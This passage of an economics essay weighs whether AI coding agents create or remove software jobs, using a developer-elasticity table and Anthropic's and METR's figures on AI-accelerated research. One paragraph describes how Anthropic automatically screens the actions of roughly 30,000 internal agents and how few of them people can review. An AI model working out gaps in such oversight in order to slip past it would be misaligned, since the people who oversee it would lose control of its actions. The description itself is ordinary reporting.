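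Agents do best when success is easy to measure. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. The error count showed whether the fixes worked, but a new feature for hotels has no such measure on the day it is released. Results on agents that release new features without supervision are also much harder to find.

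Anthropic has also tested judgement directly. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

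Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to create work for engineers because AI is a poor substitute for them. Schmidt disagrees, contrasting AI agents with the steam engines of Jevons's day. Every new engine needed people to run it, so more engines meant more jobs, whereas an agent can build and maintain a restaurant's software without a developer. Growth in software protects engineers if each new product needs one to look after it, but mostly means more work for agents if one engineer can look after a hundred products.

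### When the last human stage goes

Suppose developers at the invented company spend 20% of their time deciding what to build, 50% writing code, and 30% testing and releasing it, and can move freely between these tasks. If agents take over all the writing, each product needs half as many developer hours, so each developer finishes twice as much. Faster agents can't raise that further while people still do the other tasks. If agents also take over testing and release, each developer finishes five times as much as at the start.

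The table puts these numbers into Bessen's simple model, where developers are the only cost and wages stay the same.

| Work left for people | Software per developer | Developers, elasticity 0.5 | Developers, elasticity 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Deciding, testing and release | 2 | 71 | 141 |
| Deciding | 5 | 45 | 224 |
| None | – | 0 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the number of developers more than doubles, then falls to zero when agents take over the last stage. Data from the first three rows would be excellent evidence that AI creates programming jobs, but useless for predicting the fourth. The sixty years of growth after FORTRAN have the same weakness as evidence, because people still wrote every program throughout that time.

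The data can also lead a manager to underestimate how much agents could raise output. While people still do the testing and release, much faster coding brings few extra releases, as it did on GitHub. In the example, output per developer rises from twice its old level to five times when agents take over those steps, although coding gets no faster at that point.

The change would probably be more gradual. If agents did half of the testing and release work, output per developer would be 2.9 times its original level, which is between the two rows. The change would also reach some software long before the rest. The office worker's seven-minute script already needs no human work beyond the request and a quick look at the result, while a bank may keep people checking its payment system for years after agents could do it.

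Customers can be a bottleneck too. Hotels have to train their staff to use new features, so they can adopt only so many a year, however fast developers produce them.

### How far the human share has shrunk at Anthropic

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* bases it on ratings from the company's own models. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research work, but none of the work measured was fully autonomous. A task that Claude leads can therefore still take up a person's time.

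Some of the supervision has become automatic as well. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and the company screens each of their actions before it runs. In more than a billion decisions that month, the screening blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. People could review that many blocked actions, but not the tens of millions a day that passed.

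In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company said human review had become a new bottleneck. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold figure to estimate how much faster research might be, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. If other work is a strict bottleneck, useful code could have increased eightfold only if coding had previously taken seven-eighths of everyone's time, well above the highest figure in the 2019 paper.

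So something besides faster coding must explain the rest. Claude may have sped up the other work too, or it may write longer programs, or engineers may be making tools they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic says that eight times the code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March it polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks this estimate is also somewhat too high.

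Progress on the models has sped up less than either figure. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Estimates differ on how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets as about a 40-fold speed-up. Redwood, an AI safety research group, guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

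The two estimates are closer than they look. In the simple bottleneck model, a 40-fold speed-up doubles the overall pace if 51% of progress depends on how fast people work, and a fivefold speed-up doubles it if the share is 62.5%. When the overall pace is near its ceiling, a small error in the human share makes a large difference to the forecast, and nobody knows that share to within ten percentage points.

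METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, which is consistent with what Anthropic said in August. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

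The twofold figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Well-defined tasks are also the easiest to do without people, because a computer can check the results. A company that sells hotel-booking software can't tell whether a new feature is good until hotels use it. The share of its work done by people may therefore shrink more slowly than Anthropic's, even if both companies use the same model.
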